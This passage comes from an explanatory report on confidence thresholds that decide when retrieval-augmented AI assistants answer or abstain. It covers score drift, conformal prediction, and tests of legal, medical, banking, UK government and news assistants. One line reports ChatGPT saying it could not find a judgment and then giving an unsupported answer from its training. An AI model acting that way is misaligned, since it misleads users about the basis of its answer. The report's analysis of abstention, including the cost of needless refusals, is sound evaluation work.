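Small changes in scores can cause large changes in pass rates. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. Averages of 0.851 for answerable questions and 0.766 for unanswerable ones give the pharmacy's pass rates. If the second average rises by 0.034, half of the unanswerable questions pass. The same happens if a new embedding model adds 0.034 to every score, but the AUROC stays at 0.93 because the order of the questions hasn't changed. A good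 AUROC therefore doesn't show that an old threshold still works.

### Why the same score means different things

Retriever training doesn't make scores comparable between questions. In *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied a single cutoff to 6,980 web search questions with 1,000 retrieved passages each. The cutoff kept 95% of the relevant passages overall, but for many questions it kept either all 1,000 passages or none. It kept none for only 0.6% of questions, so it probably failed more often by removing too little. For a question about how much the care company Right at Home pays, it kept 366 passages, including one about salaries at an unrelated company, KB Home. Only one of the top ten passages was relevant.

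How a model was trained also affects how well a threshold works. Rossi and colleagues at Walmart trained two versions of a product search model on the same type of network. One learned to separate a right product from wrong ones, and the other learned to rank a whole list. With no cutoff, 49.2% of the products were relevant. A cutoff that kept 95% of the relevant products raised that share to 57.0% with the first version and 52.2% with the second. An organisation that changes its embedding model should therefore set its threshold again. Typical values also differ widely. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a similarity cutoff of 0.3 with a small embedding model, far below the 0.75 in LlamaIndex's example.

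Steck and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). Some models learn from the dot product, the top of the cosine fraction, without fixing the embeddings' lengths. Rescaling the embeddings can then change their cosines without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a shop's model represents two products as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number in every product's list by 3 and dividing the first number in every customer's list by 3 leaves all the dot products between customers and products the same. But the two products become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8.

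*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this problem comes from training with one measure and comparing with another, and that it disappears if all embeddings have length 1. Many text retrievers are trained with cosine similarity, so the problem probably doesn't affect them much. However, the paper defends cosine similarity for ranking, and a threshold requires more than a correct ranking.

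Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that two datasets needed very different cutoffs to meet the same target. They used an entailment model to estimate the probability that a passage supports a claim, then looked for the cutoff that would keep at least one supporting passage for 90% of claims. The cutoff was about 0.08 on VitaminC, which pairs claims with slightly different versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph, and about 0.60 on FEVER, another set of Wikipedia-based claims. The FEVER cutoff kept a supporting passage for only 77.9% of VitaminC claims. The entailment model was trained on FEVER, which may partly explain its higher scores there.

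### What makes scores drift

A retriever's top score predicts success less well on logical questions than on ordinary searches, and how well it predicts success also varies by subject. Holdcroft and colleagues found an average AUROC across 11 retrievers of 0.756 for scientific claims, 0.452 for biology questions that require reasoning and 0.404 for legal questions that depend on time. Because the legal figure is below 0.5, which is chance level, a law firm with similar questions couldn't fix the threshold by choosing another minimum score. Using the score gap instead of the top score raised the biology figure to 0.629 but the legal one only to 0.511. On quantitative finance, the gap did worse than the top score (0.560 against 0.615).

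A threshold can fail in a new domain because the vocabulary is different. When Rossi and colleagues inspected the searches that lost relevant results, they found many rare words, brand names, numbers and misspellings, such as "sydeny climate". Drug names and doses are mostly rare words and numbers, so a hospital should expect similar losses. Common words can also shift scores. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word 1,000 times as common would score about 0.1 lower. The regression covers single words, so the effect on whole passages may be smaller.

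**Language and style.** *Out of Style* (2025) rewrote questions in different linguistic styles, tested them with two retrievers and nine language models, and describes RAG as fragile to such variation. A patient's question about "water tablets" may score lower than a doctor's question about diuretics, although both need the same page. Scores could plausibly drop even further when the question is in a different language from the documents.

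**Passage length.** *CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the embedding of a long text can become too general or mix several subjects. As a rough illustration, suppose a hospital merges a passage that scores 0.86 against a question with an equally long passage on an unrelated subject that scores 0. If the two embeddings are at right angles and the new embedding is their average, its cosine with the question is 0.86/√2, or about 0.61. Real models don't simply average embeddings, but a hospital that changes its chunk size should expect different scores.

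**Corpus growth.** The top score is the highest of all the passages' scores, so adding documents can raise it but not lower it. Suppose an unanswerable question has a 20% chance of matching some passage in the current collection above the threshold. If the hospital adds two more collections of the same size, and matches in each are independent, the chance rises to $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. This is close to the jump between the last two rows of the ward example. Some of the new documents will also make more questions answerable, leaving fewer unanswerable ones that could pass the threshold.

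**Outdated documents.** A page's similarity score stays the same when its contents go out of date. Suppose the pages that answer a fifth of the pharmacy's answerable questions become outdated, in line with the five-year estimate for medical sources that Ishihara and colleagues cite. The threshold still passes 760 questions, so coverage doesn't change, but the collection now has a current answer for only 576 of them, or 76%, down from 95%.

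### Who gets the worse service

A single threshold for everyone can meet its target on average and still fail one group. Suppose the hospital wants 90% of answerable questions to pass, and staff ask 80% of these questions while patients ask 20%. If 95% of the staff's questions pass but only 70% of the patients' do, the average is 90%. The threshold then blocks 30% of the patients' answerable questions, six times the rate for staff.

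A group can also get more bad answers instead of more refusals, as on the children's ward. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) explains that a guarantee that holds on average still allows large differences between groups. It cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can promise exactly the same reliability for every possible input unless its outputs become too broad to be useful. A hospital can still measure reliability in each group it cares about and set a threshold for each.

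### A threshold for each domain

The simplest remedy has three steps:

1. Collect questions from each department or user group, and have people mark which ones the collection can answer.
2. For each group, choose the threshold that gives an acceptable balance between errors and withheld answers.
3. Use the user's department, or software that classifies the question, to select the threshold for each new question.

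Jenkins and Cardei grouped FEVER claims crudely, by the first letter of the related Wikipedia page, and set a separate cutoff for each group with at least 30 examples. The share of claims for which the system kept a supporting passage rose from 83.3% to 86.9% with a target of 90%, and from 91.4% to 94.6% with a target of 95%. They chose this method after seeing that the original results were below the targets, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

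Thresholds are unreliable when they are based on small groups of questions. If a threshold passes 90% of a department's answerable questions, a test on 30 of them will typically give a figure about five percentage points too high or too low.

The third step can also go wrong if the software misjudges the domain. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adjusts the cutoff using a classifier's estimate of the domain, and proves a guarantee only for the case where that classifier's probabilities are well calibrated.

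### Turning scores into probabilities

Another remedy is to convert each similarity score into an estimated probability that the passage is relevant. Rossi and colleagues' version, the Cosine Adapter, works as follows:

1. Keep the embedding model fixed, and collect pairs of questions and passages that people have labelled relevant or irrelevant.
2. Train a small neural network to read a question's embedding and output the settings of a conversion formula for that question.
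3. Apply the formula to every passage's score, then use one threshold on the resulting probabilities.

The simplest version uses the same logistic formula as Joren and colleagues' gate to turn a cosine of $x$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(mx+c)})$, where the network outputs $m$ and $c$. The earlier questions about the kidney dose and the vaccine both had a top score of 0.86. If the network has learned that dosing questions attract many near misses, it might output $m=20$ and $c=-18$ for the kidney dose, which gives 31%, and $m=20$ and $c=-15$ for the vaccine, which gives 90%. The network receives only the question, so it can't detect that nobody loaded the kidney table. The kidney question would still get 31% if its top passage had the same score and contained the right dose.

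In the test with 1,000 passages per question, the adapter removed 84.9% of the passages while keeping 95% of the relevant ones. The cutoff on raw cosines removed 64.9%. On Walmart's live site, filtering with the adapter raised the precision of the top five results by 5.3% for the searches it affected, with no significant change in orders.

Dividing each score by the question's top score takes less compute than the adapter, and it gave slightly higher precision when the search returned only ten passages. But this method always gives the best passage a score of 1, so a gate can't use it to decide when to abstain.

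The adapter needs new training for each dataset, because its probabilities depend on how common relevant passages were in the training data. If only that share changes, a simple correction works. The hospital multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old ones:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

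For the move from the pharmacy to the ward, the ratio is (0.4/0.6)/(0.8/0.2), or one sixth. Multiplying by this ratio changes odds of 18 to 1 to 3 to 1, so a probability of 95% correctly becomes 75%. If near misses also pass more often on the ward, the true probability is 55%, but the correction still gives 75%.

### Setting a cutoff by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Goo and colleagues used to flag unsupported citations, sets a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee attached. Rouzrokh and colleagues apply it to retrieval in four steps:

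1. Write several hundred questions that the collection can answer, similar to those that users will ask.
2. For each question, go down the ranked passages to the first that contains the answer, and record its similarity score.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ recorded scores from highest to lowest, and take one of them as the cutoff.
4. For each new question, give the language model every passage that reaches the cutoff.

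The standard rule for the third step is to take the score in position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 questions and an error rate of 10%, this is the 180th score, which we'll suppose is 0.71. When a new question arrives, the score of its answer passage is equally likely to fall in any of 200 positions among the 199 recorded scores. In 180 of those positions it is at least 0.71, so the system keeps the passage at least 90% of the time.

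This share is the inclusion rate. Papers on conformal prediction call it coverage, but it isn't the share of questions the system answers. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the new question could swap places with any of the 199 without changing the odds.

In Bayes' rule, the method controls $a$ but not $b$ or $\pi$. The calibration questions all have answers in the collection, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the pharmacist's question, which has no answer there, and the adult page passes easily with a score of 0.86. Rouzrokh and colleagues present the method without test results.

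A small trial by Jenkins and Cardei shows how much this omission can matter. They ran a full system on 60 questions and split its answers into 194 claims. The search had found a supporting passage for only 18 claims, and the system kept such a passage for 17 of them, which exceeded the 90% target. But it also labelled 54.5% of the other 176 claims as supported. So at most 18 of the roughly 114 claims it labelled as supported (16%) actually had support. The trial was unusually hard because most of the claims were statements about missing information.

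### What the guarantees cost

A guarantee can cover the answer as well as the retrieval, but the system may then have to give several answers. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets one conformal cutoff for passages and another for answers. The model answers 30 times from each passage that meets its cutoff. The software then groups answers with the same meaning and keeps the groups that are common enough. If the passage step fails at most 4% of the time and the answer step at most 6%, the final set contains a right answer at least 90% of the time.

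The table shows the average number of different answers in each set with GPT-3.5.

| Questions | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned five names, including both the right answer, James Mason, and Garland herself. A list of nine possible doses wouldn't help a pharmacist much. The researchers also tested only questions for which the search had found the relevant passage and at least one of the 30 answers was right. Real users' questions wouldn't all meet those conditions.

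Conformal-RAG, a 2025 method by Feng and others, instead deletes claims from a single answer. As Rehman and Yeh describe it, each claim $c$ in the answer to question $x$ gets the score

$$R(c)=\max\left(0,\ \max_d\ \cos(x,d)\cos(c,d)\right)$$

where $d$ runs over the retrieved passages. A claim scores high if some passage is close to both the question and the claim. For each calibration answer, the software records the score needed to remove every unsupported claim, and the conformal rule turns those records into a cutoff. The target is the share of answers in which every remaining claim has support.

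A strict cutoff can meet the target by deleting nearly every claim, because an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. Rehman and Yeh tested the method on systems that search several times. They used GPT-4o-mini first, then the newer GPT-6 Luna in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), where the model decided whether to search again. The table shows results at a 95% target.

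| Model | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers met the standard, but mostly because they were empty. Raising the target from 85% to 95% reduced the share of answers with any content from 46.4% to 9.7%, and the remaining answers were no more reliable. GPT-6 Luna did better. Without the filter, 65.3% of its answers were fully supported.

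These figures come from 60 questions per dataset, 30 of them used for calibration. Each model judged the support for its own claims. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the rule sets the cutoff at the highest of the 30 recorded scores, so a single odd answer can determine it.

### When the guarantee lapses

If new questions differ from the calibration questions, the answer passage's score is no longer equally likely to fall in every position, and the guarantee fails. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves a limit on the damage:

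$$\text{inclusion rate}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\epsilon-\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With 199 calibration questions, a 90% target and a distance of 0.2, the inclusion rate could fall to 69.5%. In the paper's tests, which calibrated on school maths problems, the results stayed above the limit. But a hospital cannot easily measure $\epsilon$ for next month's questions.

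A threshold can miss its guarantee even when the calibration and test data come from the same dataset. When Jenkins and Cardei took calibration and test claims from FEVER in their original order, the inclusion rate was 83.3% against a target of 90%. Over five shuffled draws, it averaged 88.6%. For passages that contradict a claim, the original order gave 67.3% against a target of 80%. A hospital that calibrates on January's questions and uses the cutoff in June also has an unshuffled split.

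Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that the guarantee for filtered answers did not hold when the questions changed or distracting text appeared. They assumed that the search always finds the right material, so a real system can also fail by missing that material. They conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

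One fix gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures resemblance with embeddings. When the subject changed, its inclusion rates on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, were consistently better than the standard method's. For a question from the children's ward, past questions about children's doses would count most in setting the cutoff. If the calibration set has none, the hospital has to collect and label some before it can rely on the cutoff there.

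## What have tests of legal, medical and other deployed systems found?

Outside testers have found frequent errors in products that answer from documents, and many of the wrong answers cite genuine sources. These tests seldom show whether a threshold failed, because most vendors don't disclose what determines when their products answer. The only published results on thresholds come from a bank's test of its own system.

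### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In spring 2024, a team led from Stanford University tested three legal research tools whose vendors had made strong claims, such as "hallucination-free" citations. The tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reports the peer-reviewed results.

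The researchers registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions and 70 depended on a place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand as one of three types:

- Accurate answers are right and cite sources that support them.
- Incomplete answers are refusals, or right answers without citations for their key claims.
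- Hallucinated answers contain false information or cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

The last type therefore includes both wrong answers and correct answers that cite the wrong source. For example, an answer that correctly says the US constitution protects same-sex marriage counts as hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out the incomplete answers.

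| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI left the most questions without a complete answer, yet nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a confidence threshold works well. Magesh and colleagues attribute the missing answers to the tool's narrow collection, which contains articles by in-house lawyers rather than cases and statutes.

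LexisNexis said that every prompt passes at least five "checkpoints", and Thomson Reuters mentioned "checks and balances", but the researchers could not find out what similarity threshold the tools used, if any. They could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they looked for likely causes of the hallucinated answers. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
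|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (for example, wrong court or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Westlaw's search results often looked relevant, but the model then misread them. A similarity threshold would probably have let most of those answers through. One answer described *Robers v. United States* as a Supreme Court ruling that a lender who receives a loan's collateral has recovered part of the money. The court had ruled the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that overruled it. Both citations would pass a check that the source exists and is on topic.

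Some answers from Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If they are right, this filtering left the false claim in the answer but removed the citation that would have alerted a lawyer.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the hallucination rates aren't estimates of how often lawyers encounter these errors. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth evaluator, who worked only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of 48 answers.

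### Vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study didn't include the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers had still quoted an executive's claim that RAG cut the tool's hallucinations to nearly zero. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

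Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). It added that customers should not use the tool to replace thorough research. LexisNexis also said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. The choice of questions could explain part of the disagreement, since a vendor that tests on its customers' everyday questions should get better results than researchers who look for hard ones.

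The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), another Stanford study, which included one of the original researchers. It tested the vendors' features for comparing states with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to everything would have scored 50%.

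Westlaw's tool said yes too often, and Lexis+ AI said it too rarely. Westlaw's found 91% of the rules that existed, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI found 29%, and 69% of its yes answers were right. It often left a state off its list, which a lawyer would read as a no. This is worse than an abstention because the user doesn't know that anything is missing. On a subset of 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all of them changed half of Lexis+ AI's answers and raised its accuracy from 66% to 83%.

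The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendors. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background to each question. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83% at first and 92% after they found that 135 of its 181 apparent false alarms were real laws missing from the key. They didn't make the same full correction for the commercial tools, but when they checked three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct results.

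Other products have done better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports a July 2025 test of ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. On the questions they answered, the products scored 78–81% for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also covered citations and presentation, were 74–78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Graders could give partial marks, so these scores are not the percentage of answers that were correct.

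The products rarely abstained. Alexi reported that it couldn't find the right documents for 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT did so for 8 each. Technical faults stopped Midpage from answering another 3 and Counsel Stack from answering 4. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment and then gave an unsupported answer from its training.

Vals AI let vendors withdraw their results before publication, which probably makes the published results look better. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, so the test can't show whether Westlaw or Lexis+ AI has improved since 2024.

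### Medical answers and their sources

In medicine, SourceCheckup tests whether the web pages that a model cites support its claims. As described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it has four steps:

1. A language model writes a question from a medical text.
2. The model under test answers in two or three sentences, with a web source for every medical fact.
3. Software splits the answer into separate medical facts.
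4. The test checks whether the cited pages support each fact.

The prompt tells the model to answer and to back up every fact, so the test isn't designed to measure abstention. The third step also discards statements about the answer's limits, so a model gets no credit for warning that its sources don't cover kidney failure. One of the systems tested, GPT-4 with Bing search, searched the open web. A hospital assistant restricted to approved guidance would probably cite better pages.

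### A bank's gate

In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) at the US bank Capital One give the details that the legal vendors withheld. The bank's customer-support staff use an assistant that searches about 8,500 internal documents. A small neural network uses the answering model's internal activity to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, and the assistant hides the answer if that estimate is below a threshold.

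This score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.663 for the model's token probabilities and 0.590 for Vectara's faithfulness checker. The table shows the published precision and withholding rates converted to approximate numbers per 1,000 answers.

| Threshold | Answers withheld | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 51 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 299 | 35 | 234 |
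| 0.9 | 520 | 14 | 434 |

The lowest threshold stopped about half of the errors. Raising it to 0.5 doubled the number of withheld answers but stopped only about 16 more errors. Huang and colleagues emphasise the 0.5 threshold. With it, 95% of the answers shown were correct, up from 90% with no threshold, but nearly four in five of the withheld answers were also correct.

The bank ran this test itself and can't release the data. The labelled examples were deliberately chosen to include both answers that staff had rated good and answers they had rated bad, so the 90% starting accuracy may not hold in ordinary use. The researchers also assumed that the search had worked, although its first ten results had a recall of only 0.84. In one of their examples, a question about the payment deadline for a type of card can bring up similar documents for several versions of the card. The model could be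 just as confident when it picks the wrong version as when it picks the right one.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions from the UK government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in its earliest tests, and says the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two pilots. In the second, the agency used subject experts and automated tools to review the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions.

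If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the questions the system answered, 100 in-scope questions would produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate ones and 12 non-answers. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

The agency describes its gate in more detail than the legal vendors do. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), a language model first sorts each question by type, such as a greeting or a request for advice. One check then blocks inappropriate questions, and another examines the answer before the user gets it. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer. The description doesn't mention a score threshold, so the 12% of questions that went unanswered can't be attributed to one.

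In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK body that helps people with tax, ran a small test of the assistant using common tax questions and found serious errors. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives no count of questions or error rate, but reports that accuracy seemed lower than 90%. In one answer, the assistant said that someone who gives a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. UK tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a lot of tax.

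Another question was whether a person with a £33,000 pension has to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating benefit that the government takes back from people with incomes above £35,000. The assistant answered no, suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance. But the limit applies to all taxable income, and the user had mentioned only a pension. A check that compares the answer with the page could easily pass it. A better gate would make the assistant ask about other income first, and the agency has since added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests.

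### News assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest news test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded more than 3,000 answers, according to Çıtak (2026).

Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included false claims attributed to broadcasters that hadn't made them. Major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

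The BBC's earlier test, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about its own news. The comparable figure in the newer study was 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The products have changed a great deal since October 2025, and the broadcasters are looking for ways to repeat the test regularly.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the legal ones, because an answer with a missing attribution can be entirely true, and because the assistants search the open web, where a poor source may cause an error. The companion guide by the EBU and BBC counts both an overconfident tone and a refusal to answer a legitimate news question as faults. A stricter confidence threshold would therefore reduce overconfident answers but increase refusals of legitimate questions.

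### What an error costs, and who catches it

A threshold that suits one sector can be wrong for another even if the scores are equally good, because the cost of a wrong answer differs. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, uses a simple measure for legal citations. If $k$ is the cost of a wrong citation relative to a needless review, then

$$\text{total cost}=k\times\text{wrong citations}+\text{needless reviews}$$

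Suppose releasing a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as withholding a right one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being wrong, the expected harm is $kp$ from releasing it and $1-p$ from withholding it, so releasing it does less harm when $p<1/(1+k)$. With $k=1$, the system should answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. With $k=10$, it should withhold any answer with more than about a 9% chance of error.

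By Capital One's figures, the 0.1 threshold is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as withholding a right one. The stricter thresholds are worthwhile only if it does roughly nine times as much harm, though that ratio is uncertain because the published figures are rounded. Bank staff who get no answer can still search the documents themselves, so a needless refusal wastes some of their time. A member of the public who gets no answer from GOV.UK Chat may have to phone a helpline or give up.

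In law, Demir found that a cautious model can abstain needlessly several times for each error it avoids. He gave models 5,314 excerpts from court opinions and asked them to choose what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the excerpts, he had replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly picked an option in 38% of those excerpts. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected the right option in 26% of the other excerpts, compared with under 8% for Gemini. On these two kinds of error alone, Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks and at least 660 more needless abstentions. It is the better choice only if a wrong citation does more than about five times as much harm as a needless lookup. Demir knows of no measured value of this ratio, $k$, for legal research.

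Documents also change at different speeds. News can go out of date within hours. A bank controls its own procedures, and its legal and risk staff vet them. In law, a single ruling can overturn a rule that thousands of older documents still describe. In a preliminary trial for the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for US abortion cases, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The case it cited, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, was still good law and merely described the old standard, so checking the cited case's status would not have caught the error.

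Lawyers have a professional duty to check answers from AI research tools, but Magesh and colleagues point out that verifying every claim and citation by hand cancels much of the time saved. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described Westlaw and Lexis answers that sounded reasonable but cited cases that didn't support them, a problem that became clear only on reading the cases.

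Many errors still reach court. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations from all kinds of AI tools. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. They have no lawyer to read the cited case before they file, so the first person to check the citation may be the judge or the other side's lawyer.

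## How should a gate be tested before anyone relies on it?

An organisation should test a gate on its own questions, at the threshold it plans to use, and count the wrong answers that get through. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the harm to avoid, and decide how many right answers it would take to make up for one wrong one.
2. Collect real questions, including some that the documents can't answer or can answer only in part.
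3. Run the system with the gate off, and label each answer for correctness and, separately, for faithfulness.
4. Split the questions into two sets. On the first, plot selective accuracy against coverage and choose a threshold.
5. Apply that threshold unchanged to the second set, and report the results for each department or user group.
6. After launch, keep grading a sample of answers, and repeat the test whenever the system changes.

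### The price of a wrong answer

The comparison of costs used for the bank's gate also works as a scoring rule. A right answer gains one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then gains $p-k(1-p)$ points on average, so releasing it is worthwhile when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good ($k=4$), the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If a hospital decides that one wrong dose does as much harm as 99 right answers do good, the minimum rises to 99%.

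Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connected this arithmetic to how developers test language models. Most benchmarks set $k$ at zero, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models optimised for such tests learn to guess. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points for a target of 90%.

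Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it decline questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt, and the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the $k/(k+1)$ rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But their stated confidence was far too high, so every score was still below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

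### Questions the documents can't answer

The best source of test questions is a record of what people have asked, such as the hospital pharmacy's enquiry log. A random sample preserves the real mix of questions. The hospital should add more examples of rare, dangerous questions, such as those about doses in kidney failure, and report the results for these separately so that they don't distort the overall rates.

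Unanswerable questions take more work, because someone has to confirm that the answer is absent. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes a free tool, KnowOrNot, that makes questions unanswerable by removing their answers. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. The tool discards overlapping questions, then removes one question-and-answer pair from the collection, asks that question and checks whether the system declines to answer.

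One test gave GPT-4o 331 questions about Singapore government policy. With a basic prompt and no documents, the model declined 1.8% of the questions. It declined 40.2% when it also received five retrieved passages, and 60.7% when a stricter prompt told it to rely only on those passages. Even with the stricter prompt, only a third of the answers it gave were at least partly right. A web-connected model was not a reliable substitute for an answer key in grading, because it accepted 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual.

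The hospital could do the same by deleting one drug's kidney dosing table from a test copy of its guidance and then asking for the dose. Real documents often give the same figure in several places, so the hospital would have to delete every copy.

Another option is to freeze the collection at a past date and ask about later changes, as *DeclineCraft* does. It manually reviewed every unanswerable question, discarded 21 malformed ones and excluded words such as "recently" that would give the answer away. It also placed each question in a realistic situation. Without those situations, all ten models correctly abstained more often, so bare questions probably make a system look safer than it is.

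Some questions are only partly answerable. A pharmacist might ask for the dose in kidney failure and whether to give the drug with food, when the adult page covers only food. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* grades each part of its three-part questions separately. The material often invites an unsupported inference. In one case, readers learn that a family has paid the UK's immigration health surcharge but not what the payment covers, so they might assume that all the family's healthcare is free.

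### Labels, and who assigns them

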